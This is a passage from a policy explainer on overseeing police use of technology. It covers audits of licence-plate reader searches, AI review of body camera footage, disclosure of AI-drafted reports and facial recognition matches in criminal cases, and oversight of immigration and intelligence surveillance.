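About 70% of agencies answered the first survey and nearly all answered the second, so a change in who replied cannot explain the fall. But the answers were self-reported, and the commission's staff could not determine whether the agencies fully complied. The logs gave a better idea of the scale of the sharing, showing that Virginia agencies had shared data with 800 agencies in other states since the law took effect. Dana Schrad of the state's police chiefs' association said that some departments had not known whether Flock had switched the sharing off for them.

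### The vendor's reforms and the missing warrant

On 13 August 2026, nine days after the Post's investigation, Flock announced new controls. Langley (2026), in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, set out four main changes:

- By the end of 2026 every police customer must use Audit Assistance, a tool that flags unusual searches. Kantra (2026) gives the example of an officer who searches for one plate under several case numbers.
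- The system will lock out a user whose searches look abnormal until an administrator has reviewed them.
- Officers must enter a case code for every search. They can skip it in an emergency, but the system will flag the search for review.
- Each city can choose the offences for which outside agencies may search its cameras, and so block immigration searches.

The new seven-day default for retention does not bind existing customers, who keep their current periods unless they choose to change.

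Flock's Audit Assistance tool has helped to expose some misuse. Flock released it in April 2026, describing earlier auditing as "manual, tedious, and reactive" (Augusta CEO, *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance*, 2026). Police in Albany, Georgia, fired five officers after the tool flagged their searches, and the sheriff of Bibb County credits it with exposing misuse by three deputies. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) reports that Savannah's police fired six employees, including four officers, after learning of misuse through Flock's audit function.

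In *Despite New Updates, Flock’s Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (2026), the ACLU doubts that the changes will work. A filter that Flock introduced in June 2025 to block forbidden searches still let officers search if they typed "investigation" or even "hehehe". Flock then replaced the text box with a menu of acceptable reasons. A case number is harder to invent if the software checks it against the department's records, but an officer can still enter a real case's number for an unrelated search, and only comparing the search with the case file would reveal that.

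The ACLU also points out that nobody independent has evaluated Audit Assistance. The arrests do not show whether it catches 95% of offenders or 5%. An outside auditor could find out by drawing a random sample of searches, identifying the improper ones from the case files, and counting how many of those the tool had flagged. If 1% of searches are improper, the auditor would have to check about 3,000 files to find about 30 improper ones.

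The Institute for Justice's more basic objection is that the announcement never mentions warrants, so officers would still decide for themselves whom to search for. Flock responds that it is neither "capable or responsible for mandating a warrant". Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Fairfax County, Virginia, who now advises agencies and vendors, warns that waiting for a judge could delay the response to an urgent threat.

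The institute is right to distinguish audits from warrants. A judge decides on a warrant before the officer sees anything, whereas an audit starts after the officer knows where the driver has been. Quinn's concern is reasonable for a kidnapping but much weaker for a search through a month of old journeys, and the law already allows emergency searches without a warrant. Auditors would still need the log under a warrant rule, because anyone with a login could run a search, and they would have to match each search with a warrant.

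### Do audits deter misuse?

Keeping a log of searches is not enough to deter misuse. Langley told the Post that Flock cannot change human nature but can make sure officers know they "will be held accountable". Yet the system recorded every one of the Braselton chief's searches, and he continued for 13 months. In Idaho, the sheriff searched for his wife's car in the weeks after a prosecutor complained about him to the attorney general. Police in Niceville, Florida, fired an officer over 192 improper searches. He said his department did not audit its system nearly "as much as they should".

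These cases cannot settle the question, because they don't include officers whom audits deterred. The 46 Flock cases among 140,000 active users come to about one in 3,000, but they include only officers who were caught. The same limit applies to the number of known cases, which an investor in Flock calls "infinitesimally small".

In the Institute for Justice's database, most entries that credit an audit are from June 2026 or later, after Flock released its tool. The tool may have found misuse that departments would have missed, or the publicity may have made police chiefs look harder. Neither explanation shows whether misuse fell.

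A proper test of auditing would measure the share of improper searches in random samples before and after audits begin, and compare agencies that start early with those that start late. Flock could have randomly chosen which agencies got the audit tool first. Once all its police customers have the tool, there will be no comparison group left.

Even without such a test, random audits are more likely to deter long campaigns of tracking than a single search. If auditors check 3% of searches, an officer who makes 100 improper searches has about a 95% chance of having at least one checked, while an officer who makes one has a 3% chance. But a single search can be enough to do harm. In Kansas, a police lieutenant used Flock to track his former wife, and described to her the day care centre whose location she had hidden from him. He later pleaded guilty to stalking.

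## Using AI on body camera footage to check the police

Search logs show what officers looked up, but not how they treat people on the street. Body cameras record that, but hardly anyone watches the recordings.

New York police recorded about 4.7 million videos of investigative encounters in 2023. A court-appointed monitor has overseen the force since 2013, when a federal judge found that officers were stopping and frisking people without reasonable suspicion and on the basis of race. The monitor's team reviews about 575 encounters a quarter, or roughly one for every 2,000 videos.

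Sergeants and lieutenants also review officers' reports of stops, but in the second quarter of 2025 they judged only 2% of stops and 4% of frisks unlawful, while the monitor found 9% and 21% in its own sample. They also can't review stops that officers don't report. Officers must file a report whenever they detain someone, but about 41% of stops in the monitor's 2024 audit had none. The share had fallen to 27% by the second quarter of 2025. If the officer labels an unreported stop as a casual conversation and makes no arrest, the body camera recording may be the only evidence of it.

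Software can transcribe all the recordings and rank them, so that reviewers start with those most likely to show a problem.

### Teaching software to recognise a stop

In April 2026 the monitor, Mylan Denerstein, gave the court *Stanford Study of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2026), which tested this method. The researchers were Rob Voigt of UC Davis, Nicholas Camp of the University of Michigan, and Dan Sutton and Jennifer Eberhardt of Stanford.

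New York law sorts police encounters into four levels. At the lower two, an officer may ask questions but the person is free to leave. At level three, the officer detains the person, which requires reasonable suspicion. Level four is an arrest or summons, which requires probable cause. The researchers wanted to know whether software could detect from the words alone that an encounter had reached level three or above.

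The software learned from 2,858 encounters that experts had judged. Of these, 1,702 came from a study by Doherty and Chen (2025), *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices*, in which two retired state judges reviewed each encounter and a third settled disagreements. The monitor's team had judged the other 1,156, all of which officers had labelled level two.

A service from the camera maker Axon transcribed the footage's audio. It made about 31 errors per 100 words, and the researchers called its attempts to tell speakers apart "largely unusable", so they used the transcripts without relying on who had said what.

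Their best model was simple. It took the 5,000 most common words and short phrases and measured how prominent each was in a transcript, giving less weight to phrases that appear in nearly all of them. In training, it gave each phrase a weight *w*, which was positive if the phrase pointed towards a stop. For a new transcript with phrase values *x*, it calculates

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

probability of a stop = 1 / (1 + e^−(A × score + B))

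where *b*, *A* and *B* are constants that the training also sets. Phrases such as "we stopped you" and "put your hands" raise the score. The second formula turns the score into a usable probability, so that about six in ten recordings with a probability of 60% should really be stops. Larger language models did no better on this task, and the simple model lets an auditor see which phrases produced a result.

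The researchers trained each model on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the remaining fifth, doing this five times with a different test fifth each time. They used equal numbers of both kinds of encounter, so random guessing would be right half the time.

| What the model had to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correctly documented stops and genuine low-level encounters | 91.0% |
| All stops and all low-level encounters | 81.7% |
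| Undocumented stops and genuine low-level encounters | 72.9% |
| Unlawful and lawful stops | 71.6% |

An auditor looking for stops that officers mislabelled should expect the 73% figure. Better transcripts would help, since accuracy on the second task was about 88% for transcripts that people had corrected and 81% for the rest.

### Half the undocumented stops in a quarter of the recordings

The researchers then tested whether the model could have saved the monitor's team time. The 1,156 recordings that officers had labelled as level two included 216 undocumented stops (18.7%). If reviewers had watched only the 300 recordings that the model ranked highest, about a quarter of the total, they would have seen about 109 undocumented stops (36.3% of the 300), or half of all those in the sample. A random 300 would have contained about 56.

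The model still missed about 107 stops in the other 856 recordings. Some of these were probably stops because of things a transcript does not contain, such as several officers surrounding a person so that he could not reasonably walk away. Reviewers therefore also need to check a random sample of recordings, as they do when auditing search logs.

The study compared the model only with random selection, although the monitor could target its reviews without AI. In its 2023 sample, the specialised Neighborhood Safety and Public Safety Teams documented about 47% of their stops, compared with 66% for patrol officers. Watching more of those teams' recordings would also find more undocumented stops. A fair test of the software would measure how much it improves on that approach.

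The study's estimate for the whole department is also too high. The seven recordings with the highest scores were all undocumented stops, and the report treats them as the top 3% of recordings. In 2025 officers labelled about 183,000 recordings a month as low-level, so 3% would give 5,490 almost certain undocumented stops a month. But seven is 3% of the 216 undocumented stops and only 0.6% of all the recordings in the study, which gives about 1,100 a month. Even that assumes every recording the model scores this highly is an undocumented stop, and a model that was right 65% of the time would still get seven out of seven about once in 20 tries.

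Undocumented stops are also rarer in the department's footage as a whole. The retired judges found them in about 3% of the encounters that officers had labelled as level one or two. If the model made errors at the same rate on that footage, and reviewers used the same cut-off, only about 7% of the flagged recordings would be undocumented stops, so reviewers would have to check only the highest-scoring ones. But 1,100 good leads a month would still be far more than the monitor's team can find now, since it reviews about 190 encounters a month.

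### Consent searches and race

Police may search someone without a warrant if the person freely agrees. The New York police force's guide suggests that officers say "I can only search you, if you consent", ask whether the person understands, and then ask permission. The researchers looked for this wording in transcripts of 1,770 stops from 2023 in which officers reported asking for consent.

Counting all speakers, the word "search" appeared in 46% of the stops and "consent" in 12.7%. Only 3.2% contained all three of "consent", "search" and "you understand". Even after a generous allowance for transcription errors, at least 75% of the stops did not include the word "consent".

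Officers often used vaguer language. In 36.7% of the stops they asked some form of "can I check", which makes a search sound minor. In 16.8% they asked some form of "do you mind", and answering "yes" to that can mean either "yes, I object" or "yes, go ahead". When one officer asked, "Do you mind if I take a look?", the person replied, "No, I don't want you to take a look."

The researchers also compared the recordings with the officers' forms. In about 48 of the stops, someone, almost always a member of the public, said "don't consent", "not consent" or "no consent". Officers had recorded consent in about half of these. Some people may have changed their minds, but a reviewer could check 48 recordings in a few days, and could not identify them from the forms alone.

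The study's model rated the language of encounters that officers had labelled as low-level. It found encounters with Black and Hispanic people more like stops than those with white people and people of other races, by 5.5 to 10.3 percentage points after the researchers allowed for sex, borough and local crime. The researchers also estimated how likely each stop was to be unlawful. For undocumented stops, the estimate was about 17 points higher for Hispanic people and 22 points higher for Black people. The gap was much smaller for documented stops, and was not statistically significant after they allowed for the same factors.

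These figures are the model's estimates, not legal findings. The model could have learned to associate the way Black New Yorkers speak with stops, because 57% of the encounters with Black people in the data were stops, compared with 30% for white people and people of other races. The researchers checked this by training a model only on encounters with Black people. The gap for low-level encounters remained at about seven points, which is good evidence against this explanation. However, they did not report whether the transcription software makes more errors with some groups than with others.

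Some differences don't depend on the model's estimates. Some form of "do you mind" came up in 20.6% of consent searches of Black people and 15.3% of other consent searches, and officers gave Black and Hispanic people about 20% more commands.

### Commercial software that scores officers

Police departments can already buy software that scores officers' behaviour on camera. One evaluation, *Artificial intelligence in police research*, checked such scores against a randomised trial in Virginia Beach, where officers either received de-escalation training at once or waited a year for it. Human observers had coded hundreds of body camera clips from before and after the training. They found that trained officers were more likely to start a personal conversation, were less likely to repeat commands, and showed slightly more empathy.

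The researchers then ran the same clips through TrustStat, a commercial program that rates officers for respect, calm, tone, clarity and rapport. The software had no information about which officers had been trained. Trained officers scored significantly higher for respect, calm and tone, so both methods suggested the training had improved how officers spoke to people. But the software did not reproduce the finding about personal conversations.

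The two methods' results were only loosely related. Officers who repeated commands tended to get lower scores for respect, but the correlation was −0.38, so one measure accounts for about 14% of the variation in the other. The clarity score rose when officers gave more commands and fell when the observers saw empathy, so a department that rewarded high clarity scores might encourage the behaviour the training was meant to reduce.

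Polis Solutions makes TrustStat and sold the training, so it has an interest in scores that show the training worked. The company would not explain how the software calculates its scores, citing trade secrets. The human coding was independent of the software and is stronger evidence for the result.

Truleo, a competing product, transcribes footage, rates officers' professionalism and flags incidents for supervisors. In Aurora, Colorado, incidents of profanity, insults and threats fell by 57% among 220 officers during a six-month trial, according to The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras*. *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) reports two randomised trials, which appear to be the one in Aurora and another in Richland County, South Carolina. Unprofessional conduct fell significantly in the department under a consent decree, a court-enforced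 agreement to reform. Officers in the agency without outside oversight had more interactions that were highly professional. Two agencies are too few to tell whether oversight caused the difference.

A smaller trial in two Arizona departments had weaker results. *AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* reports that officers reviewed by Truleo for six months received more high ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant. Use of force fell significantly in one department, Apache Junction. The combined result for both departments was less certain because the researchers tested many outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely.

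Truleo also produced the professionalism ratings in the Arizona trial. When a product coaches officers and grades them, a better grade may only mean that they have learned what raises the grade. Use of force and complaints are better measures because other people record them.

### Polite officers and unlawful stops

An officer who is polite while breaking the law can get a high professionalism score. In Police Magazine, Truleo described a model that detects empathy, gratitude, questions, explanations, and words such as "sir" and "ma'am". But in the New York study, phrases such as "explain to you" and "want business card" were among those that predicted an unlawful stop. Officers may explain themselves more when the person they have stopped objects.

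The New York researchers suggest that some officers ask "do you mind" to soften an awkward request. A score that rewards courtesy could therefore encourage this wording, which leaves people unsure whether they can refuse.

One solution is to train software on legal judgments, as the New York team did, and report courtesy separately. This approach is less accurate. Software can detect swearing from a single word, but whether an officer had reasonable suspicion often depends on what the officer saw before speaking.

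### Objections from officers and their unions

A police union can object that software reviewing every minute of footage treats all its members as suspects. Cameras also pick up private talk between partners, and managers could use the archive against critics. Officers may also fear that a wrong score from the software will damage their careers. According to *Body Cameras, Big Data, and Police Accountability*, some policies already limit the use of recordings to evaluate or discipline officers.

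The concern about wrong scores is justified, because nearly two-thirds of the 300 recordings that the New York model ranked highest did not show undocumented stops. An agency should therefore not act on a flag until a person has watched the recording, and the officer should be able to see the flag and reply. The agency can protect private conversations by analysing only encounters with the public. It can protect officers who criticise it by forbidding managers to select individual officers for analysis without a written reason.

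Officers' privacy is a weaker reason to reject AI review of the footage altogether. Officers use public power over people who did not choose to be filmed, and supervisors may already watch the recordings. The software can also identify good police work. NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024) describes a feature that lets supervisors send an officer a clip with a compliment.

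### When chiefs do nothing

Finding misconduct has little effect if the people in charge don't act on it. In 2024 the New York force's own quality reviewers identified more than 4,000 improper stops, frisks or searches. Eight led to formal discipline by a commander, and another 110 to a negative comment in a feedback system. Software that found twice as many cases would not have changed how rarely commanders acted on them. In a February 2025 memorandum, the police commissioner acknowledged the problem and wrote that the department could not let officers repeat the same errors without consequence.

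Chiefs and cities can also stop using AI to review footage. Months before the researchers reported the fall in unprofessional conduct, Aurora decided not to renew its $250,000 contract with Truleo. The city may have had good reasons, but nothing required it to wait for the evidence. In Vital City's *Use AI to Analyze Bodyworn Camera Footage*, the New York researchers write that the technology is ready and that the only remaining barrier is "the will of local leaders". If so, the departments that most need the review can decline it unless a court or legislature requires it.

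### Searching the public with the same index

Software that makes officers' conduct searchable can do the same for the conduct of the people they meet. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (Srbinovska, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system from Rochester that was meant to study respect and de-escalation. It stores summaries in a database indexed by speaker and theme. A supervisor could use such an index to find every time an officer shouted, and a detective could use it to look for everyone who mentioned a certain person or protest.

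Some commercial software already scores members of the public. Arnold Ventures' *A Process and Outcome Evaluation of Automated Body Worn Camera Review Technology*, which describes the Arizona research, lists measures of community members' "gratitude, risk, and noncompliance". These scores are likely to be less reliable than those for officers, because the camera's microphone is on the officer's chest, and the Rochester researchers found civilians' speech harder to separate accurately. A person who argues with an officer could be exercising a right, and might never learn that software had rated him as noncompliant.

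*Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work* (Heydari, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025), a civil liberties evaluation of Truleo, warns that departments increasingly use body cameras to investigate the public.

Technical limits can reduce this risk. With the New York model, the agency needs to keep only each recording's number and its probability of showing a stop, so it can delete the transcript after scoring. Reviewers then could not search for a name or a face. The researchers also ran everything on their own encrypted computers and sent nothing to outside AI services. But an agency that holds the footage can still build a second index for investigations, so the law also has to forbid that or require a warrant for it.

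### What makes the review a real check

Control of the footage affects the quality of the review. New York's police required transcribers to work inside Axon's platform, which they found so difficult that many left the project. The researchers had hoped to correct most of the transcripts but corrected only 341. Two California cities gave the same team full access, and it analysed more than 1.3 million videos. Heydari and colleagues argue that footage should be "civic data" that belongs to the public, so that researchers and oversight bodies can use it without depending on the police. They can be given access without publishing videos of people at the worst moments of their lives.

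Departments often delete footage sooner when it isn't evidence in a case. Recordings of undocumented stops are likely to be in that category, since more than half of the undocumented stops that the retired judges found did not end in an arrest. The oversight body therefore needs to analyze the footage, or copy a sample, before the deletion date.

An outside body should also choose the questions the software is used to answer. A police chief may ask whether officers are polite, while a monitor will ask whether people were free to leave and whether they agreed to a search. An independent tester should check the software against recordings labeled by lawyers or retired judges. The contract should not go to a vendor that refuses to explain its scores, as Polis Solutions did.

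The list of flagged recordings should go to the outside body and the chief at the same time, so that nobody can quietly remove recordings from it. As with search audits, the public should see the results. These should be broken down by unit, but officers' names can be left out until a disciplinary case is complete.

Each confirmed case should lead to a consequence by a set deadline. At a minimum, the department should correct the record and tell the person officers stopped about the violation. A chief who decides against discipline for repeated or deliberate violations should have to give the outside body written reasons.

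Checking the recordings that the software flags takes staff. Reviewers who watched the top 1% of New York's low-level recordings would have about 1,830 to watch each month. At half an hour each, that is 915 hours, or the work of about six full-time people. A city that buys the software without hiring reviewers will have a long list of possible violations that nobody has checked.

The software also can't flag an encounter that nobody recorded. The Council on Criminal Justice notes that many officers do not switch on their cameras consistently, and that cameras work best where a department already has strong training, supervision and oversight. Reviewers should compare the recordings with dispatch records and investigate when video is missing, so that officers can't avoid review by leaving their cameras off.

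## Telling defendants and courts what the AI did

Disclosure is a check on police use of AI because it gives defendants the evidence they need to find mistakes in their cases. Auditors and monitors check only a sample of what police do, while a defendant concentrates on one case and may go to prison if nobody finds a mistake in it. The police have less reason to look, because they could lose a suspect they believe is guilty.

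In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the defendant and is material to guilt or punishment. It later extended the rule to evidence that undermines a prosecution witness. But most American criminal cases end in a guilty plea, and in *United States v. Ruiz* (2002) the Court held that prosecutors need not disclose evidence that undermines their witnesses before a plea agreement. A defendant may therefore have to decide whether to plead guilty before he learns that software drafted the police report or picked him out as a suspect.

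### From recording to signed report

Axon's Draft One writes police reports from body camera recordings, and Truleo sells a similar tool. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), an analysis for California lawmakers, describes how an officer uses them:

1. She records the encounter on her body camera and describes aloud what she sees, because the software works only from the sound.
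2. She uploads the video and selects the type of incident, such as a traffic violation.
3. A language model writes a narrative from the audio, with bracketed blanks for further details.
4. She fills in the blanks and changes whatever she thinks is wrong.
5. She signs the report to confirm that it is accurate, and it goes into the department's records.

Officers without such a tool write from memory, sometimes with the help of the footage, and have to work out for themselves what happened and in what order. An officer who uses one reads a finished account before she has written her own. She still has to add anything the microphone missed, such as where a suspect's hands were, but she fits it into a story the software has already arranged.

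The draft can also include things that nobody said, because the model produces a likely narrative from the audio and its training rather than a transcript. The committee gives a healthcare example in which a patient with HIV mentioned pine needles in the yard and a drafting tool described the patient as an intravenous drug user.

In Heber City, Utah, an officer's camera picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, and the report-writing software wrote that the officer had turned into a frog. A sergeant quoted in Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* said the incident taught the department the importance of correcting the drafts. Any reader would catch that mistake. *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, gives a more worrying example, in which a draft says a suspect reached "into" his waistband when he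 only reached "toward" it. That change could justify a search or a shooting, and a tired officer might not notice it.

Such errors matter most early in a case, when prosecutors decide on charges and judges decide on detention from the report alone. They can also survive until trial, because an officer who rereads the report before she testifies may repeat the software's wording as her own recollection. The ACLU considers this contamination of memory impossible to solve even in theory. A department could reduce it by having officers record a short account before they see the draft, and keeping the recording, but this would use up some of the time the tool is meant to save.

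The vendor may also have an interest in what the report contains. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, notes that a company selling other police equipment could train its model to leave that equipment out or present it favourably. Axon, for example, also makes the Taser. If the AI leaves something out and the officer does not notice, comparing the draft with the signed report will not reveal the omission, so the defence also needs the recording.

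### Whether the tools save time

Vendors market these tools mainly as a way to save time. Code Four, a newer product that about 165 agencies use, advertises that it cuts report writing time by an average of 65% for $50 per officer per month, according to SmarterArticles. Axon's chief executive has said that Draft One could free up 25% of an officer's time, Techdirt reports. Only officers who now spend more than a quarter of their time on reports could save that much.

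Independent studies have not found these savings. In 2024 the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues published a randomised trial of Draft One, covering 85 patrol officers and 755 reports, and found no significant difference in writing time. In 2025 Walley and Glasspoole-Bird found that a different AI tool added 18.5 minutes per incident. Checking and correcting a draft may take as long as writing one. Models have improved since the 2024 trial, so a department considering a current product should run its own trial.

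Adams and colleagues then tested quality in a study published in May 2026. They gave 80 police reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One, to 92 officers of sergeant's rank or above, who had spent an average of 22 years approving reports. The officers did not know which reports were AI-assisted, and when asked to guess they did no better than chance. They rated each report for clarity, completeness, grammar, accuracy and usefulness. AI did not reliably improve overall scores, and the AI-assisted reports scored lower on accuracy, by enough to move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th.

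This is moderate evidence that the drafts are less accurate. The ratings measure how accurate the reports seemed, not errors counted against the footage. The accuracy result had a p-value of 0.038, so a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time if there were no real difference. But with five ratings, the chance that at least one would fall below the usual 5% threshold by chance is up to about 23%. The finding that experienced supervisors could not recognise AI-assisted reports matters more for courts. If they cannot, people who read the report later can't be expected to either, so the report itself has to include a statement that AI helped write it.

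### Laws on disclosure and first drafts

California's legislature passed SB 524 in 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. Under section 13663 of the state's Penal Code, every AI-assisted report must name the program and state that AI wrote it "either fully or in part". The officer must sign the report to verify that they reviewed it and that its facts are true. The agency must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the software and which footage it processed.

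The AI's first draft is the most useful part of the record for a defence lawyer. Comparing it with the signed report shows what the officer corrected, and if she changed nothing, the lawyer can ask how carefully she read it. EFF argues that vendors deliberately built the technology to obscure which words came from the software and which from the officer. The bill's author told the committee that products already had the bill's other main features, such as a disclosure line and an audit trail, but did not list the first draft among them. Associations representing police chiefs and officers opposed the bill.

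The law has several gaps:

- It requires agencies to keep the first draft but not to give it to the defence, so a defendant has to ask for it.
- It doesn't require them to keep later versions.
- It states that a draft is not the officer's statement. A lawyer may therefore struggle to present the draft as an earlier, contradictory account by the officer, but can still ask why she changed it.
- It covers software that drafts from camera recordings or dictation. An officer who types notes into an ordinary chatbot is probably outside it, and so may be one who uses AI to write a sworn statement for a warrant, which Code Four's software can also do.
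- The section sets no penalty and does not bar a report that breaks the rules from court.

Few other states have such a law. When California's governor signed the bill, EFF named Utah as the other example for states to follow. Wyoming does not require police to disclose AI use or keep the draft, although police in Casper, Evanston and Sheridan are testing AI on reports and evidence. Courts can act without a statute. The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026) reports that a court commissioner in Arizona cited a lack of information about AI's role in two cases, one of them a domestic violence arrest. Prosecutors then emailed police proposed wording for disclosures, as *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reported in November.

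### When software supplied the suspect

After an armed robbery at a phone shop in Hudson County, New Jersey, in 2019, a state intelligence centre searched for the robber's face and found no match. Police sent the video to New York, where a detective took a still image from it, searched the city's databases and offered Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. According to New Jersey Courts, police then showed two eyewitnesses his photograph among five others, and both picked him. Arteaga lived in Queens and said he had never been to New Jersey. Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) reports that police had little other evidence.

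The software had chosen Arteaga for his resemblance to the robber, so the eyewitnesses were not an independent check on the match. The same was true of the detective who compared Angela Lipps's photographs. To test the identification of Arteaga, the defence had to find out how he got into the line-up.

Arteaga asked for thirteen items and a trial judge refused. In *State v. Arteaga*, Mawla (2023), writing for an appeals court, reversed that decision, and the court ordered all thirteen. The main ones each answer a question about the match:

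| Item | What the defence can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Original search image and every edited copy | Whether the face was clear, and whether an analyst altered it |
| Candidate list, with ranks and scores | Who else resembled the suspect, and how closely |
| Software name, version and error rates | Which accuracy tests apply |
| Size and source of the database | How many lookalikes it probably contains |
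| Analyst's report, notes and training | Why the analyst chose one candidate over the others |

A log of every search would include the failed one in New Jersey, which the list left out. That search could help the defence if Arteaga's photograph was already in the database there, because the software would then have had a chance to find him and did not.

Other New Jersey defendants began requesting the same thirteen items. One was Tybear Miles, whom prosecutors charged with a murder in Jersey City in 2021. An informant who had not seen the shooting recognised a man in street footage as "Fat Daddy" and gave police his Instagram username. An officer ran the profile photograph through a facial recognition system and reported a "positive match" for Miles. Records that prosecutors later disclosed showed that one search had ranked him eighth out of ten.

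In June 2026 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled unanimously on what the state had to disclose to Miles. In *State v. Tybear Miles*, Fasciale (2026) wrote that judges should not apply the thirteen items mechanically, because what a defendant needs depends on the case. But the state had to disclose which software police used, its version, performance and database, and how police had used it, including the images and the candidates. The court expected most cases to require at least this much.

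Prosecutors had argued that the search was irrelevant because they would not use it at trial and the informant would have led police to Miles anyway. The court answered that the results could help Miles question the people who identified him, show that the police investigated badly, or argue that somebody else committed the crime. No witness had named him as the shooter, and seven other candidates had ranked above him in one search.

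The opinion also shows why the defence needs the complete list. Its account of the facts describes the second search as returning five different images of Miles in the top five places, which supports the match, but its legal analysis describes five other people, which undermines it. A proper search log would also have shown where the results came from, which was unclear because the state police had no record of a search in the case.

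The ruling concerned facial recognition, but its reasoning also applies to licence plate alerts. A defendant needs the photograph to check whether the software misread a character, and the time-stamped hot list entry to check whether the car was still listed as stolen. The search log shows whether an officer looked for the car before or after the event that supposedly made it suspicious.

### The trade-secret objection

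Vendors and police object that disclosure would expose a company's trade secrets. NJSACOP (2025), the association of New Jersey police chiefs, argued that Miles wanted source code for a tool that had played "only a minimal role" in his case. The objection has some force, because a company loses something valuable if competitors get its code, and demanding code in every case would cause long disputes over a tool that often only supplied a lead.

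However, most of what a defendant needs is not secret. The search image, the candidate list and the log are police records. The chiefs accepted that defendants could learn how police had used the software, and the state's attorney general agreed that prosecutors should disclose basic facts about the search. The serious dispute is about the code. New Jersey handles it with a test from *State v. Pickett* (2021), a case on DNA software. The party that wants to keep the code secret must first show good cause. The defendant must then show a particular need for it, and the judge considers expert evidence, how specific the request is, and whether a protective order could keep the material confidential. Arteaga had an expert's declaration, but Miles's lawyer told the court he did not know whether the code would help, so the court left the question open.

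A working copy of the software is often more useful than the code, because a neural network's score for two faces depends mainly on numbers set in training, which the code for running it does not explain. An expert could run the version the police used on the same photograph, and on photographs known to show different people, to see how often it produces a false match. A judge can also require this access under a protective order. If the vendor refuses, the judge can bar the prosecution from using identifications that came from the match, since the police chose a vendor that would not let anyone check its product.

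### Evidence lost to automatic deletion

Disclosure rules don't help if the records have already been deleted. In *State v. Simonson*, police in Washington State found a man accused of possessing a stolen vehicle partly through an alert from a Flock license plate reader. The system deleted some of the plate images under a 30-day policy because nobody had archived them. In January 2026 the state's Court of Appeals refused to suppress the evidence. Flock Safety's *Washington Court of Appeals Upholds Automated License Plate Readers as Constitutional* (2026), the vendor's account, presents the ruling as a victory but concedes that deleting data can raise questions about preserving evidence.

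In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), the Supreme Court held that police violate due process by failing to preserve potentially useful evidence only if they act in bad faith. Routine deletion on a published schedule rarely counts as bad faith. Some states give defendants more protection. Arizona judges, for example, can tell jurors that they may assume the lost evidence would have hurt the prosecution.

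Short retention periods protect drivers' privacy, but they can harm a defendant whose alibi is in the deleted data. If a camera photographed his car across town at the time of a robbery, he has 30 days, or 21 in Virginia, to learn about the charge, find a lawyer and ask for the image. Virginia requires police to keep data for a continuing case, but in practice the police decide which images are relevant, and they may overlook one that clears the suspect.

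Lawmakers can solve this without keeping everyone's records longer. The software could automatically save the photograph, list entry and log whenever police mark an alert as leading to an arrest. Lawmakers could also let a defendant's lawyer preserve all images of the client's car with a simple request, and a court could hold the copies so that police cannot search them for other purposes.

### What a judge should order produced

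1. *A list of every AI tool that police used in the case*, including tools that supplied only a lead and searches that found nobody.
2. *For an AI-assisted report*: the first draft, any later versions that survive, the full recording, and the program's name and version.
3. *For a face match*: the original and edited images, the complete candidate list with scores, the software version and threshold, its error rates, the database details and the analyst's notes.
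4. *For a plate alert*: the photograph, the hot list entry with its last update, and the other sightings of the car that police viewed.
5. *The search log entries* for the defendant, his car and the image, with the officer's stated reason.
6. *Access to test the software*, under a protective order, if the defendant shows a particular need.

At the first hearing, before any retention period runs out, the judge should order police to preserve all of this. The judge should also set a date for handing it over that falls before the defendant has to answer a plea offer.

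## Overseeing immigration and intelligence agencies

Most people watched by immigration and intelligence agencies never appear before a judge who could order the agency to hand over its records. In deportation cases, the government does not have to provide a lawyer, the judges work for the Department of Justice, and officers can deport some people without a hearing. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Lopez-Mendoza* (1984) that the exclusionary rule generally does not apply in deportation hearings, so a lawyer gains little by proving that agents found her client unlawfully.

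Secrecy also defeats lawsuits. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate court order for each person. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged the law because they regularly spoke to people abroad whom the government was likely to target. The Supreme Court dismissed the case five to four because the challengers could not prove that the government had intercepted their communications. The government had assured the justices that criminal defendants could bring such a challenge, since prosecutors had to tell them about evidence from this surveillance, but prosecutors had not been doing so.

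Once this came out, the government notified several defendants. One was Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn man already in prison for trying to support a terrorist group. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) discusses his case. In a ruling published in January 2025, more than 13 years after his arrest, a judge held that the FBI had needed a warrant to search its Section 702 data for information about him. She still admitted the evidence under the good-faith exception.

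### Substitutes for an open court

*A secret court* can approve surveillance in advance, as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court does in the United States. To watch someone inside the country, the government must normally show the court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. The judge usually hears only the government, so no one present has a reason to point out what an application leaves out. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications the court had approved to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser.

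*Legislative committees* can question agencies about classified programmes, but their members cannot make the answers public. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency (NSA) collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was wrong but could not say so. The public found out three months later, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about the collection.

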